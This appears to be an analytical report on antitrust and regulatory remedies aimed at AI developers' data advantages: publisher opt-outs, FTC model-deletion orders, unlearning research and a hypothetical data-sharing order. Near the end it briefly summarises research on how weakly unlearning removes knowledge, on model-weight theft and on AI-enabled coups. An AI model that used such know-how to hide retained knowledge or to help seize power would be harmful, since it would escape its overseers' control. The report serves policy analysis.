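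Whether Article 5(2) covers AI training is unsettled. If Google trained Gemini on people's search histories, it would seem to be using data from one service in another. But the Higher Regional Court of Cologne read the rule narrowly in May 2025, when a consumer group tried to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court held that Meta was not combining data in the sense the rule forbids, because it was putting fragments from both services into one training set without linking the posts of any particular person. This was an urgent proceeding, and a court could decide differently after a full trial, as could the EU's Court of Justice.

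If the Cologne court is right, the article restricts the building of personal profiles but leaves model training mostly unrestricted, because training doesn't require linking posts by the same person. It would restrict a company whose main product is a chatbot even less, because such a company trains the chatbot on conversations with it, so the data never moves from one service to another. The article also doesn't apply to web text, licensed archives or practice tasks that contain no personal data, or to companies the Commission has not designated as gatekeepers.

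### Letting publishers refuse AI but stay in search

Publishers that block Google's crawler to keep their articles out of its AI systems also lose search traffic, because the crawler collects each page once and both the search engine and the AI systems can use the stored copy. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Google's existing control, Google-Extended, never covered AI Overviews, and Judge Mehta refused to order a broader control because the case was not about publishers.

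Publishers worry about losing visitors to AI Overviews. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. The summary may not explain the whole difference, since Google shows summaries more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

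The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has imposed the most direct rule so far. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search. Under a 2024 law, this lets the CMA set rules for Google without proving a violation. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers stop it from using pages collected for search to train, fine-tune or ground its AI. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also tell publishers how often people see and click their content in its AI features.

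Google raised two main objections. First, it said that it also uses the models behind its AI features to judge a page's relevance, so a publisher that refused fine-tuning might rank lower. Second, it warned that if publishers could refuse training and grounding separately, they could free-ride by allowing grounding, which sends them visitors, and refusing the training that makes the product possible.

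The CMA thought Google could limit the effect on ranking. It kept fine-tuning in the rule because Google might otherwise use it to get around a publisher's refusal to allow grounding. But it did not require separate controls for each use or each AI feature, partly because too many options might confuse publishers. Outside search, a publisher therefore still has a single control for both training and grounding, which largely addresses Google's complaint about free-riding.

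Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could see the purpose of each visit and block the AI crawler themselves. But Google could still have passed pages from its search index to its AI teams, so the CMA would have had to monitor the company's internal systems anyway. It concluded that crawling the whole web twice would cost far more and achieve about the same.

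Google said it could stop adding a publisher's pages to its models but could not remove pages it had already used, and the CMA's rule does not require it to. The CMA also lets Google use withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets, because anyone can use those datasets, but Google cannot pay another company to crawl the site. This exception makes sense if the aim is to end Google's special access, but it means a publisher cannot really keep its archive out of Google's models.

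Few publishers seem eager to use the control. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Google made it available worldwide on 31 August. A publisher that uses it must opt out of all of Google's AI search features at once. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" until they know how many visitors those features send. A publisher that opts out while others stay in may also gain little, because Google can summarize another site's account of the same news.

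Most of the UK requirement came into force on 3 December 2026, which was also the deadline for the click data. A month earlier, Google had nothing to announce about that data, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding. The CMA has said it may then work on fair terms between Google and publishers, which could include payment.

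The main criticism from outside the industry, made in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), is that the CMA's proposed rules would not address the underlying causes of Google's market power. A publisher that depends on Google for most of its readers has a weak bargaining position whatever controls Google offers it.

### The European investigation and the American lawsuits

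In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google under ordinary competition law, which requires it to prove that Google abused a dominant position. According to *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether Google gives itself privileged access to their content at the expense of competing AI developers.

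The part about YouTube is closest to the problem of exclusive training data. According to a Commission statement quoted by DW, creators cannot upload videos without letting Google use them, and YouTube's policies bar competing developers from training on them. The Commission could let creators refuse Google, which would shrink Google's training set, or make Google stop excluding competitors, which would enlarge competitors' training sets. If many creators are willing to license their videos to anyone, opening access would do more for competition.

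The investigation is still open. In July the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new control, and their answers could affect the outcome, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Five French publisher groups submitted further evidence in October, and a fine could reach 10% of Google's global revenue, according to Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026). A French press association has also asked France's competition authority to make Google pay for the content in AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026). If Google had to pay, it could still use the articles but would lose the advantage of getting them for free.

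In the United States, publishers have to make the argument themselves. Chegg, an education company, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued in September. Both accuse Google of reciprocal dealing, meaning that it makes publishers supply content for its AI as a condition of appearing in search. They rely on Judge Mehta's finding that Google has a search monopoly, so a government defeat at the D.C. Circuit would weaken their cases. They also have to show that Google harmed competition, not just that it took their readers. Google asked the court to dismiss Penske's suit in January 2026.

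### Ordering a company to destroy a model

The FTC has gone further than any of these regulators by applying its orders to models that companies had already trained. It acts mainly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and can also enforce a children's online privacy law. Its orders against three companies show what it has required.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
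|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | It misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and kept photos after people closed their accounts | The photos from closed accounts, face data from users who had not consented, and any models developed with users' photos or videos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without properly telling parents and getting their consent | The children's data and any models developed with it |
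| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | It used face recognition without reasonable safeguards, and staff wrongly treated customers as shoplifters | Customers' photos and videos from the system, and any models derived from them |

Rite Aid's case differs because the main wrong was how the company used the technology. The FTC also banned it from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them. In the Everalbum and WW cases, the wrong lay in how the companies had obtained or kept the data. A company that must delete data but can keep the model still has most of what it wanted from the data, and the FTC's reasoning in these two cases resembled the rule against keeping the fruits of a violation.

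All three companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations at trial, and no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose model deletion on a company that contested it. The orders also came late. Rite Aid had stopped using its system in 2020. Everalbum had closed its photo app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a face recognition model that used none of the app's photos.

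An AI developer that trained on chats after promising not to could face a similar order. In 2024 FTC staff warned that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive. But the FTC would have no such claim against a developer that had collected its data honestly, however large an advantage the data gave it. In this respect model deletion is even narrower than the Google judgment, which covered lawfully collected clicks because Google had gained them through unlawful contracts.

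In a 2025 copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy pirated books it had downloaded, but it kept its models. The judge had already held that training on books was fair use, while keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

### Following the data through later models

Suppose a developer trains Model A on a million conversations from users who had opted out. Model A writes practice tasks for Model B, and Model B grades the answers that train Model C. The developer also distills Model A into a smaller model, which customers adapt for their own products. By the time a regulator finds out, Model A may no longer be on sale.

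The Everalbum order covered any model the company had developed "in whole or in part" with the disputed data. The same wording here could cover Model C and perhaps the customers' versions, even if the conversations had barely affected them. An order limited to models trained directly on the conversations would cover only Model A. A court would need a way to draw a line between these extremes, such as measuring the share of a later model's training data that came from an affected model.

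Any such line depends on the developer's own records, because outsiders cannot reliably tell from a model whether it trained on a particular document. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that the standard techniques for detecting this barely beat guessing in most settings. An order would therefore be harder to enforce against a developer that kept poor records or destroyed them.

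The most certain way to comply is to train the model again without the data. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating that run would cost about $62 million, and with 16,000 chips it would take about 80 days. The developer would also have to repeat the post-training and the safety tests. Retraining is expensive, but a company that already replaces its main model several times a year could leave the data out of the next one, as long as it did not use the old model to produce training material.

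### What unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid that cost by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed an exact method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions. To remove one record, they retrain only the model that saw it. With 20 equal parts, that is at most a twentieth of the work. But if a developer has to remove 100 records scattered at random, the chance that any given part contains at least one is

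1 − (19/20)^100 ≈ 99.4%

so it would have to retrain nearly everything. The developer could instead put each publisher's or customer's data in one part, but it would have to plan this before training, and 20 models that each learn from a twentieth of the data are usually worse than one that learns from all of it.

Other methods adjust the finished model, for example by training it to give wrong answers about the material it should forget. They need little computing power and change what the model writes. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on news articles and the Harry Potter books. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text or answer questions about it. But they often made the model worse at other things, and they worked poorly when there was a lot of material to remove or when removal requests came one after another.

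Much of the forgotten material also turned out to be still there:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory. With methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the models retained rose from 21% to 83% on average.
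- Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retrained models on some of the facts they were meant to have forgotten. The models then recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the researchers had not shown them again.

These methods had mainly hidden the knowledge. One partial solution is to train a fresh model on the outputs of the one that has unlearned, so that it copies the new behaviour without inheriting the hidden knowledge. In small experiments, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found this about as robust as full retraining while using 60–80% of the computing power, a modest saving.

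Hiding knowledge can be enough for some legal purposes. A novelist may be satisfied if a model stops reproducing her book, and a private person if it stops revealing his address. A competition authority would want to remove an advantage, which is much harder to specify. If a developer's coding model improved because it was trained on millions of programmers' sessions, no list of facts or passages captures the gain, so researchers would not know what to remove or how to test whether it was gone. The developer could retrain the model without those sessions to provide a comparison, but it could then release the retrained model instead.

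### Do use limits help competitors?

The main argument for limiting how a company uses its data is that this directly reduces the advantage the data gives it. The company doesn't have to send private records to other companies, so the regulator avoids most of the privacy work that has delayed the sharing of Google's search data. A limit also gives companies less reason to deceive people to obtain data, and it can take effect before a model is trained, when compliance is cheapest.

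However, a limit can make one company's product worse without improving anyone else's. A ban on Google's use of some of its own search data probably would have done this. Similarly, if a court ordered the deletion of a medical model trained on one company's conversations with doctors, other developers would still lack those conversations, and patients might lose a useful tool.

The harm may be smaller than companies suggest. The CMA did not expect its training control to reduce the quality of Google's AI much, since Google has an enormous index and can pay for content it particularly needs. In September 2026, Google warned that a different EU remedy had made its search results worse, but all the figures behind the warning were its own, according to *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Edward Fox's experiment suggested that Google could manage with far less user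 data. If so, limiting its use of that data would do little to hurt its users or help its competitors.

Limits on using data are most promising where a company gets special terms for material that its competitors could also negotiate for. If Google needs publishers' permission, it must pay, persuade or go without, just as OpenAI and Anthropic must, and publishers can still sell to all of them. Limits on using clicks and chatbot conversations would not put competitors on equal terms in this way, because only the company that runs the service has that data.

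## What a data remedy against an AI developer would require

Competitors cannot buy an AI developer's conversations with its users, so the most direct way to reduce the advantage those conversations give the developer is to make it share some of them. A US court could order this only if the developer had broken the law. As in the Google case, plaintiffs would have to prove that the developer had monopoly power in a defined market and protected that power through exclusionary conduct. To get an order to share data as well as a ban on the conduct, they would also have to show that the conduct had helped the developer gain the data.

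### Does any AI developer have a monopoly?

OpenAI is the most likely candidate for such a remedy, because ChatGPT is the most popular AI assistant. ChatGPT's market share depends heavily on the measure used. The table compares estimates from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

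| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US web visits (Momentic) | October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% |
| Worldwide web visits (Momentic) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Monthly users worldwide (Tech Newsday) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web and app sessions (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | About 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Counts of web visits leave out mobile apps, which accounted for 75% of US use in late 2025, according to Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*. Session counts include apps, but someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times. User counts treat that person the same as someone who asks Gemini one question a month. In a case about data, session counts are probably the most useful of the three, since each session can produce training data. To judge monopoly power, a court might prefer shares of revenue.

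US courts have no fixed market-share threshold for a monopoly. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was too little. Google had 89% of US searches. ChatGPT's share of US web visits is in the range Hand called doubtful, but its share of sessions would give plaintiffs a good start in proving monopoly power.

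They would also have to persuade the court that AI assistants are a separate market from search engines. People use assistants for many things a search engine can't do, such as writing emails and code, but about half of ChatGPT prompts ask for information or advice. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT accounted for 86% of US use of five AI assistants in late 2025. When it combined search engines with the search-like part of assistant use, ChatGPT's share was 12% and Google's was 75%. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that the market includes search engines.

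In 2025, Judge Mehta found that generative AI was highly competitive, even though OpenAI estimated its own US share at 85%. That finding is now dated, since it described the field at the time of the remedies trial. He made it while deciding how to treat AI companies as possible challengers to Google, and he did not define a market for AI assistants or consider whether OpenAI had a monopoly in one.

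A court would have to consider newer evidence, much of which helps OpenAI. ChatGPT's share of worldwide web visits fell from 79% in May 2025 to 53.7% a year later, before recovering slightly. Its share of app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia figures that Fortune (2026) reported. Monopoly power has to last, and it might not if users can leave this quickly. But ChatGPT's share of sessions fell much less, from 89% in late 2025 to about 81%, and the later figure also counts DeepSeek's sessions in the total.

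An antitrust case can also fail because the market changes while the case is pending. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had to prove a current monopoly and had failed to do so, partly because TikTok and YouTube had become close competitors.

Plaintiffs could sometimes succeed without proving a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act also forbids attempts to monopolise, which require proof of intent and a dangerous probability of success. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whatever the company's market share, though courts usually expect exclusive contracts to close off at least 40–50% of the market.

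### Why lawful data is normally out of reach

If a developer with a monopoly refused to share its conversations, the refusal would almost certainly be legal, largely because of the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. Verizon had a monopoly in local telephone service in New York, and a telecommunications law required it to share its network with competitors. A customer of one competitor argued that Verizon had also broken antitrust law by filling competitors' orders badly.

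The court disagreed. It reasoned that companies invest in valuable assets because they expect to profit from them, and that competitors will build fewer of their own if they can use someone else's. Judges would also have to set prices and terms, a job they do poorly, and negotiations between competitors can turn into collusion.

The main exception comes from a 1985 case about ski resorts in Aspen. The larger company had sold a joint ticket with its only competitor for years. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the competitor lift tickets even at full price, which suggested that it was giving up sales to hurt the competitor.

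An AI developer could face a claim like the one in Aspen if it had sold data to competitors and then cut them off. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. This only slightly resembles Aspen, because Anthropic withdrew a model rather than data and had no monopoly. Most developers have never sold their users' conversations, so a court would have no earlier arrangement to restore.

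Google has to share data because it had already broken the law in another way. A plaintiff who wants an AI developer's data therefore has to find a violation other than the refusal to share it. Even then, *Trinko* limits what a judge can order. In his December 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Mehta cited its warning against duties that a court "cannot explain or adequately and reasonably supervise".

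### What kinds of conduct might break the law?

The closest AI equivalent to Google's default contracts would be a deal that makes one assistant the preset choice on a phone or computer. In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Apple and OpenAI over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices. They accused the two of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). They argued in their complaint that the deal gave ChatGPT access to iPhone users' prompts, which competing chatbots needed to improve.

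This applies the Google theory to AI, but the connection to data is weaker. When Apple announced the deal, it said OpenAI would not store requests from people who had not linked a ChatGPT account, so many of those prompts would never become training data. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk's companies dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026 on undisclosed terms but kept those against OpenAI.

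A company can also tie an assistant to a product that people already depend on, as Google tied its search engine to the Play Store. A messaging company could build in its own assistant and shut out the others. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing general-purpose chatbots off WhatsApp. If such terms bring an assistant millions of conversations, those conversations are a fairly direct result of the conduct. But Meta has a small share of assistant use, so plaintiffs in the United States might have to argue that it was attempting to monopolise AI.

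Unlike a default contract, which controls access to users, an exclusive content licence controls access to training data. If only one developer may train on a newspaper's archive, its competitors can still train on thousands of other newspapers, so one such licence would rarely shut them out of a market.

Exclusive licences could be unlawful if they covered data with few substitutes, such as most of a country's medical images or its largest collection of repair manuals. A court would also consider the contracts together, as Judge Mehta did with Google's. Twenty licences that seem harmless separately could cover most of the good sources on a subject. The developer might answer that it needed a period of exclusivity to recover the cost of digitising an archive, which would be a reasonable defence of a one-year licence but a weak one if the licence ran for ten years.

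So far, content owners have mostly sold to more than one developer. Reddit made a deal with Google in early 2024 and another with OpenAI that May. In July it blocked Bing and other search engines from its recent posts, but said its agreement with Google was not the reason. A plaintiff would have to look for side agreements to block everyone else, because even a "non-exclusive" contract may come with one.

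Buying a company for its data raises similar problems. When xAI acquired X in March 2025, Musk said the two companies would combine their data, models, computing power, distribution and staff. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and plaintiffs do not have to prove an existing monopoly. X's posts were already unavailable to many competitors before the deal, so a court would have to ask whether xAI had more reason to withhold them than X had. If it did, the obvious remedies would be to undo the purchase or make xAI license the data on the terms X offered before the deal.

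Terms that forbid competitors from training on a model's answers look least like default contracts. They restrict the use of the developer's own product. *Trinko* mostly protects such restrictions, and the Google judgment allows Google to impose comparable limits on its search results. A plaintiff would have a better case if a dominant developer used these terms to keep customers from leaving. For example, a bank that has built up a million answers from one assistant over three years, and can't use them to adapt another company's model, might stay only to avoid starting again.

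### A hypothetical case

Larch is an imaginary AI developer with 70% of AI assistant use in the US. Three years ago, it paid the country's largest discussion forum for a five-year exclusive licence to train on the forum's posts and retrieve them when answering users. The forum also agreed to block other AI companies. After a trial, a court finds that no other source has comparable first-hand advice on repairs, products and illnesses, and that the licence helped Larch keep its monopoly.

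The court would first end Larch's exclusive access to the forum's posts. In the search case, ending exclusivity left competitors without the data Google had already collected. The forum still has its posts and could then sell them to anyone, so a ban on exclusive contracts would achieve much more by itself. Judge Mehta's remedies ruling justified data sharing partly because Google could keep paying for default placement, so competitors had to win on quality. Larch could also keep paying the forum, but its payments would no longer keep the posts from others.

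The plaintiffs also want Larch's conversations. They argue that the posts improved Larch's answers, that better answers attracted users, and that those users produced more conversations. Judge Mehta rejected a similar chain of reasoning as too remote when he let Google keep its Knowledge Graph. For the same reason, a remedy would probably not cover most of Larch's conversations.

Some of its records have a closer connection. When Larch retrieves a forum post to answer a question, it can log which post it used and whether the user liked the answer. A court could order it to share those records on the following terms:

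1. **Dataset.** *Larch must supply a list of the forum posts it collected, its spam labels for them, and records of how users reacted to answers that drew on them.* The list closely follows the index data in the Google judgment, but the reaction records need new wording. The judgment identifies Google's click data by naming GLUE and RankEmbed, but Larch replaces its models too often for their names to be useful, so this clause identifies the records by the posts involved.

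2. **Recipients.** *Any company that offers a general AI assistant in the United States, or has a credible plan to, can apply unless it already has more than 10% of assistant use.* The rules on security, audits and national security carry over from search. The size limit is new. Every search competitor was far smaller than Google, but without a limit Google itself could qualify for Larch's data and add it to its own. The limit has a cost, since it excludes the companies best placed to challenge Larch soon.

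3. **Price.** *Larch can charge the marginal cost of supplying its records. Competitors must negotiate with the forum for the posts.* Judge Mehta set marginal cost for Google's index data, which had no market price. For search results he required ordinary commercial terms, after the search company Brave warned that cheap results from Google would ruin its own business of selling them. Many companies sell AI training data, including expert examples, so a court should be equally careful about making Larch give away a substitute.

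4. **Permitted use.** *Competitors can use the records to train and run their assistants, but cannot sell or share them.* This adapts the limit in the judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, but it restricts much less here, because a language model trained for an assistant can also write software or run a call centre. If a competitor published its model's weights, everyone else could use what the model had learned. A ban on publishing them would exclude open-weight developers, which offer some of the cheapest alternatives to Larch.

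5. **Privacy.** *Larch must leave out the conversations and supply only a broad topic, the posts it retrieved and the user's reaction.* A record might contain "dishwasher repair", three post numbers and a thumbs-up. Because this looks much more like a search log than a conversation does, filters designed for search could work on it. Competitors would lose the follow-up questions that explain why an answer failed.

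6. **Frequency.** *Larch supplies the list once and the reaction records every three months.* Judge Mehta's remedies ruling gave competitors a single snapshot of Google's index to help them start, and at least two releases of user-side data because training data needs updating. The distinction carries over, but two releases would be too few for a product that changes every few months.

7. **Term.** *The data order lasts two years, and the court can extend it if Larch causes delays. The ban on exclusive licences lasts six.* The Google judgment has one six-year term, which the plaintiffs and Google can end early if they agree that it is no longer necessary. Separate terms make more sense here because the records lose value much faster than the ban does.

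A one-year limit like the one on Google's placement contracts would work badly for Larch's licence, because Larch's models would keep what they had learned from the licensed data after the licence ended.

The draft doesn't remove what Larch's existing models have learned from the posts either. The plaintiffs might ask the court to let competitors train on Larch's answers, which would spread some of that knowledge without transferring private records. To get this, they would need much better evidence than the plaintiffs in the search case, who wanted Google to answer synthetic queries but called no industry witness to connect such queries to better results. Larch would reply that its answers also contain everything it learned lawfully, and that its competitors would be copying its product. Larch would probably win this argument, because the courts in the Microsoft case refused to order disclosures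 that would have allowed cloning.

### Would the data arrive in time?

The Google case took more than five years from complaint to final judgment. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began. If an AI case started in January 2027 and took as long, the judgment would arrive in early 2032, and a six-year term would last until 2038.

The Google judgment lasts six years and requires at least two data releases, but AI developers release models much more often. Momentic lists three new Claude models between 22 September and 7 October 2026, two versions of Gemini 4 on 30 September and 28 October, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Some of these six are smaller or specialised versions rather than full generations. Even so, a developer that replaced its main model only twice a year would go through twelve in six years, so a minimum of two data releases would mean one for every six models.

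The delay matters less for contracts than for data. Google's new contract rules took effect 60 days after the judgment, and a ban on exclusive licences could apply just as quickly. Plaintiffs seeking data would do better to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial. They would have to show that they were likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and few judges would order a company to hand over data on that basis. A judge might, however, suspend an exclusive licence, which the company could revive if it won.

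### Rules that need no violation

The EU and the UK can act without proving that a company broke competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the European Commission had not designated one by mid-September 2026, according to Constantin. A company normally qualifies if it is very large and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone exceeds the threshold for monthly users.

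OpenAI's duties would depend on how the Commission designated ChatGPT. Only search engines have to share query and click data. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI would have to share search data, though probably not the rest of people's conversations. If it chose virtual assistant instead, OpenAI would need consent to combine personal data across services and would have to let users move their own data elsewhere, but it would not have to give competitors a dataset.

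A user's right to move their data avoids some of the problems in the Larch example. Someone could move two years of conversations from ChatGPT to Claude and decide for themselves what Anthropic could do with them. Anthropic would get data only from people who made the effort to move it, so the right would help users switch more than it would help Anthropic train a model.

In the UK, the CMA can designate only a company with substantial and entrenched market power. Its designation of Google's search services included AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant. Recent changes in market share would make it harder to show that any assistant's market power is entrenched.

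Regulation of this kind could cover lawfully gathered data, act before a monopoly formed, and apply to several developers at once. But it would lack the constraint Judge Mehta imposed by asking how each dataset was connected to the violation, so regulators would need another test, such as whether competitors could obtain similar data at a reasonable cost.

### Spreading data or limiting its use

Ordering Larch to share its records would give more companies the means to build a good assistant, while barring Larch from training on them would make its next model somewhat worse. People who want to limit frontier AI should prefer the training ban, but a Section 2 remedy has to restore competition, which usually means better products from more companies. The Google judgment is a poor precedent for slowing AI development because it gives AI companies data they didn't have before.

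Stronger competitors push a company to keep improving, which is a benefit under the first aim but can be a danger under the second. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI system, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams could increase the danger, especially when taking risks helped a team more than skill did. The model is very simple, with a single winner and no regulator, but it shows why someone worried about safety might not want a closer race.

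Sharing data also creates security risks. Every recipient is another company that hackers can attack, and the smaller ones may have weaker defences. If the data helped more companies build highly capable models, hackers could try to steal those models' weights too. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

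Some training data is dangerous in itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model then resisted learning the subject from up to 300 million tokens of such text. An order to hand over a developer's complete dataset could undo that kind of protection by giving recipients what the developer had filtered out. A court could let the developer withhold dangerous material, but a body like the Technical Committee would have to check that the developer wasn't withholding its most valuable data too.

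Supporters of early intervention worry more about leaving these advantages with a few companies. Lina Khan, who then led the FTC, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that a handful of powerful businesses controlled the computing power and large stores of data that AI start-ups needed. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose rules for the whole AI industry, including duties to treat customers equally and limits on owning several stages of production.

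The concern is partly political. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power by doing work that now requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. That group could be a company's leaders, if their AI were far ahead of everyone else's. Having several strong developers would make such a takeover harder, but it would also give more groups access to powerful systems.

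A 1956 settlement required the Bell System, the US telephone monopoly, to license its existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that this led to more innovation, mainly by young and small companies, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut competitors out. This suggests that an order to share works better when competitors can also reach customers, though the comparison with data is loose because patents are already public and contain no private conversations.

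Advocates of restraint doubt that a lack of data keeps rivals from competing. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer argue in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024) that OpenAI took the lead in chatbots even though Google and Meta had far more data. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, warned in January 2025 that hasty regulation could stifle AI or drive its development to hostile countries, but he also urged the agency to watch the large technology companies. OpenAI's early success is good evidence that a newcomer could overtake Google without Google's data, but weaker evidence about a newcomer today, which would face an established developer with years of user conversations.

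This disagreement depends partly on how much a lack of private data holds competitors back, which experiments could help settle, and partly on whether powerful AI is more dangerous in a few hands or in many. Antitrust judges have no good way to answer the second question, but they could avoid some of the danger by favoring orders that allow new data deals over orders that require a developer to hand over copies of private records. If the forum can sell its posts to anyone, Larch's competitors get useful material, Larch doesn't have to share anyone's conversations, and the forum can still refuse a buyer it distrusts.

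Limiting frontier AI would require a different law. A Section 2 judgment binds the company that broke the law, its affiliates, and anyone knowingly acting with it. If a court barred only Larch from using certain data, other developers could still train on similar material and overtake it. A limit on the whole industry's progress would have to cover every leading developer, including those that had not broken the law.
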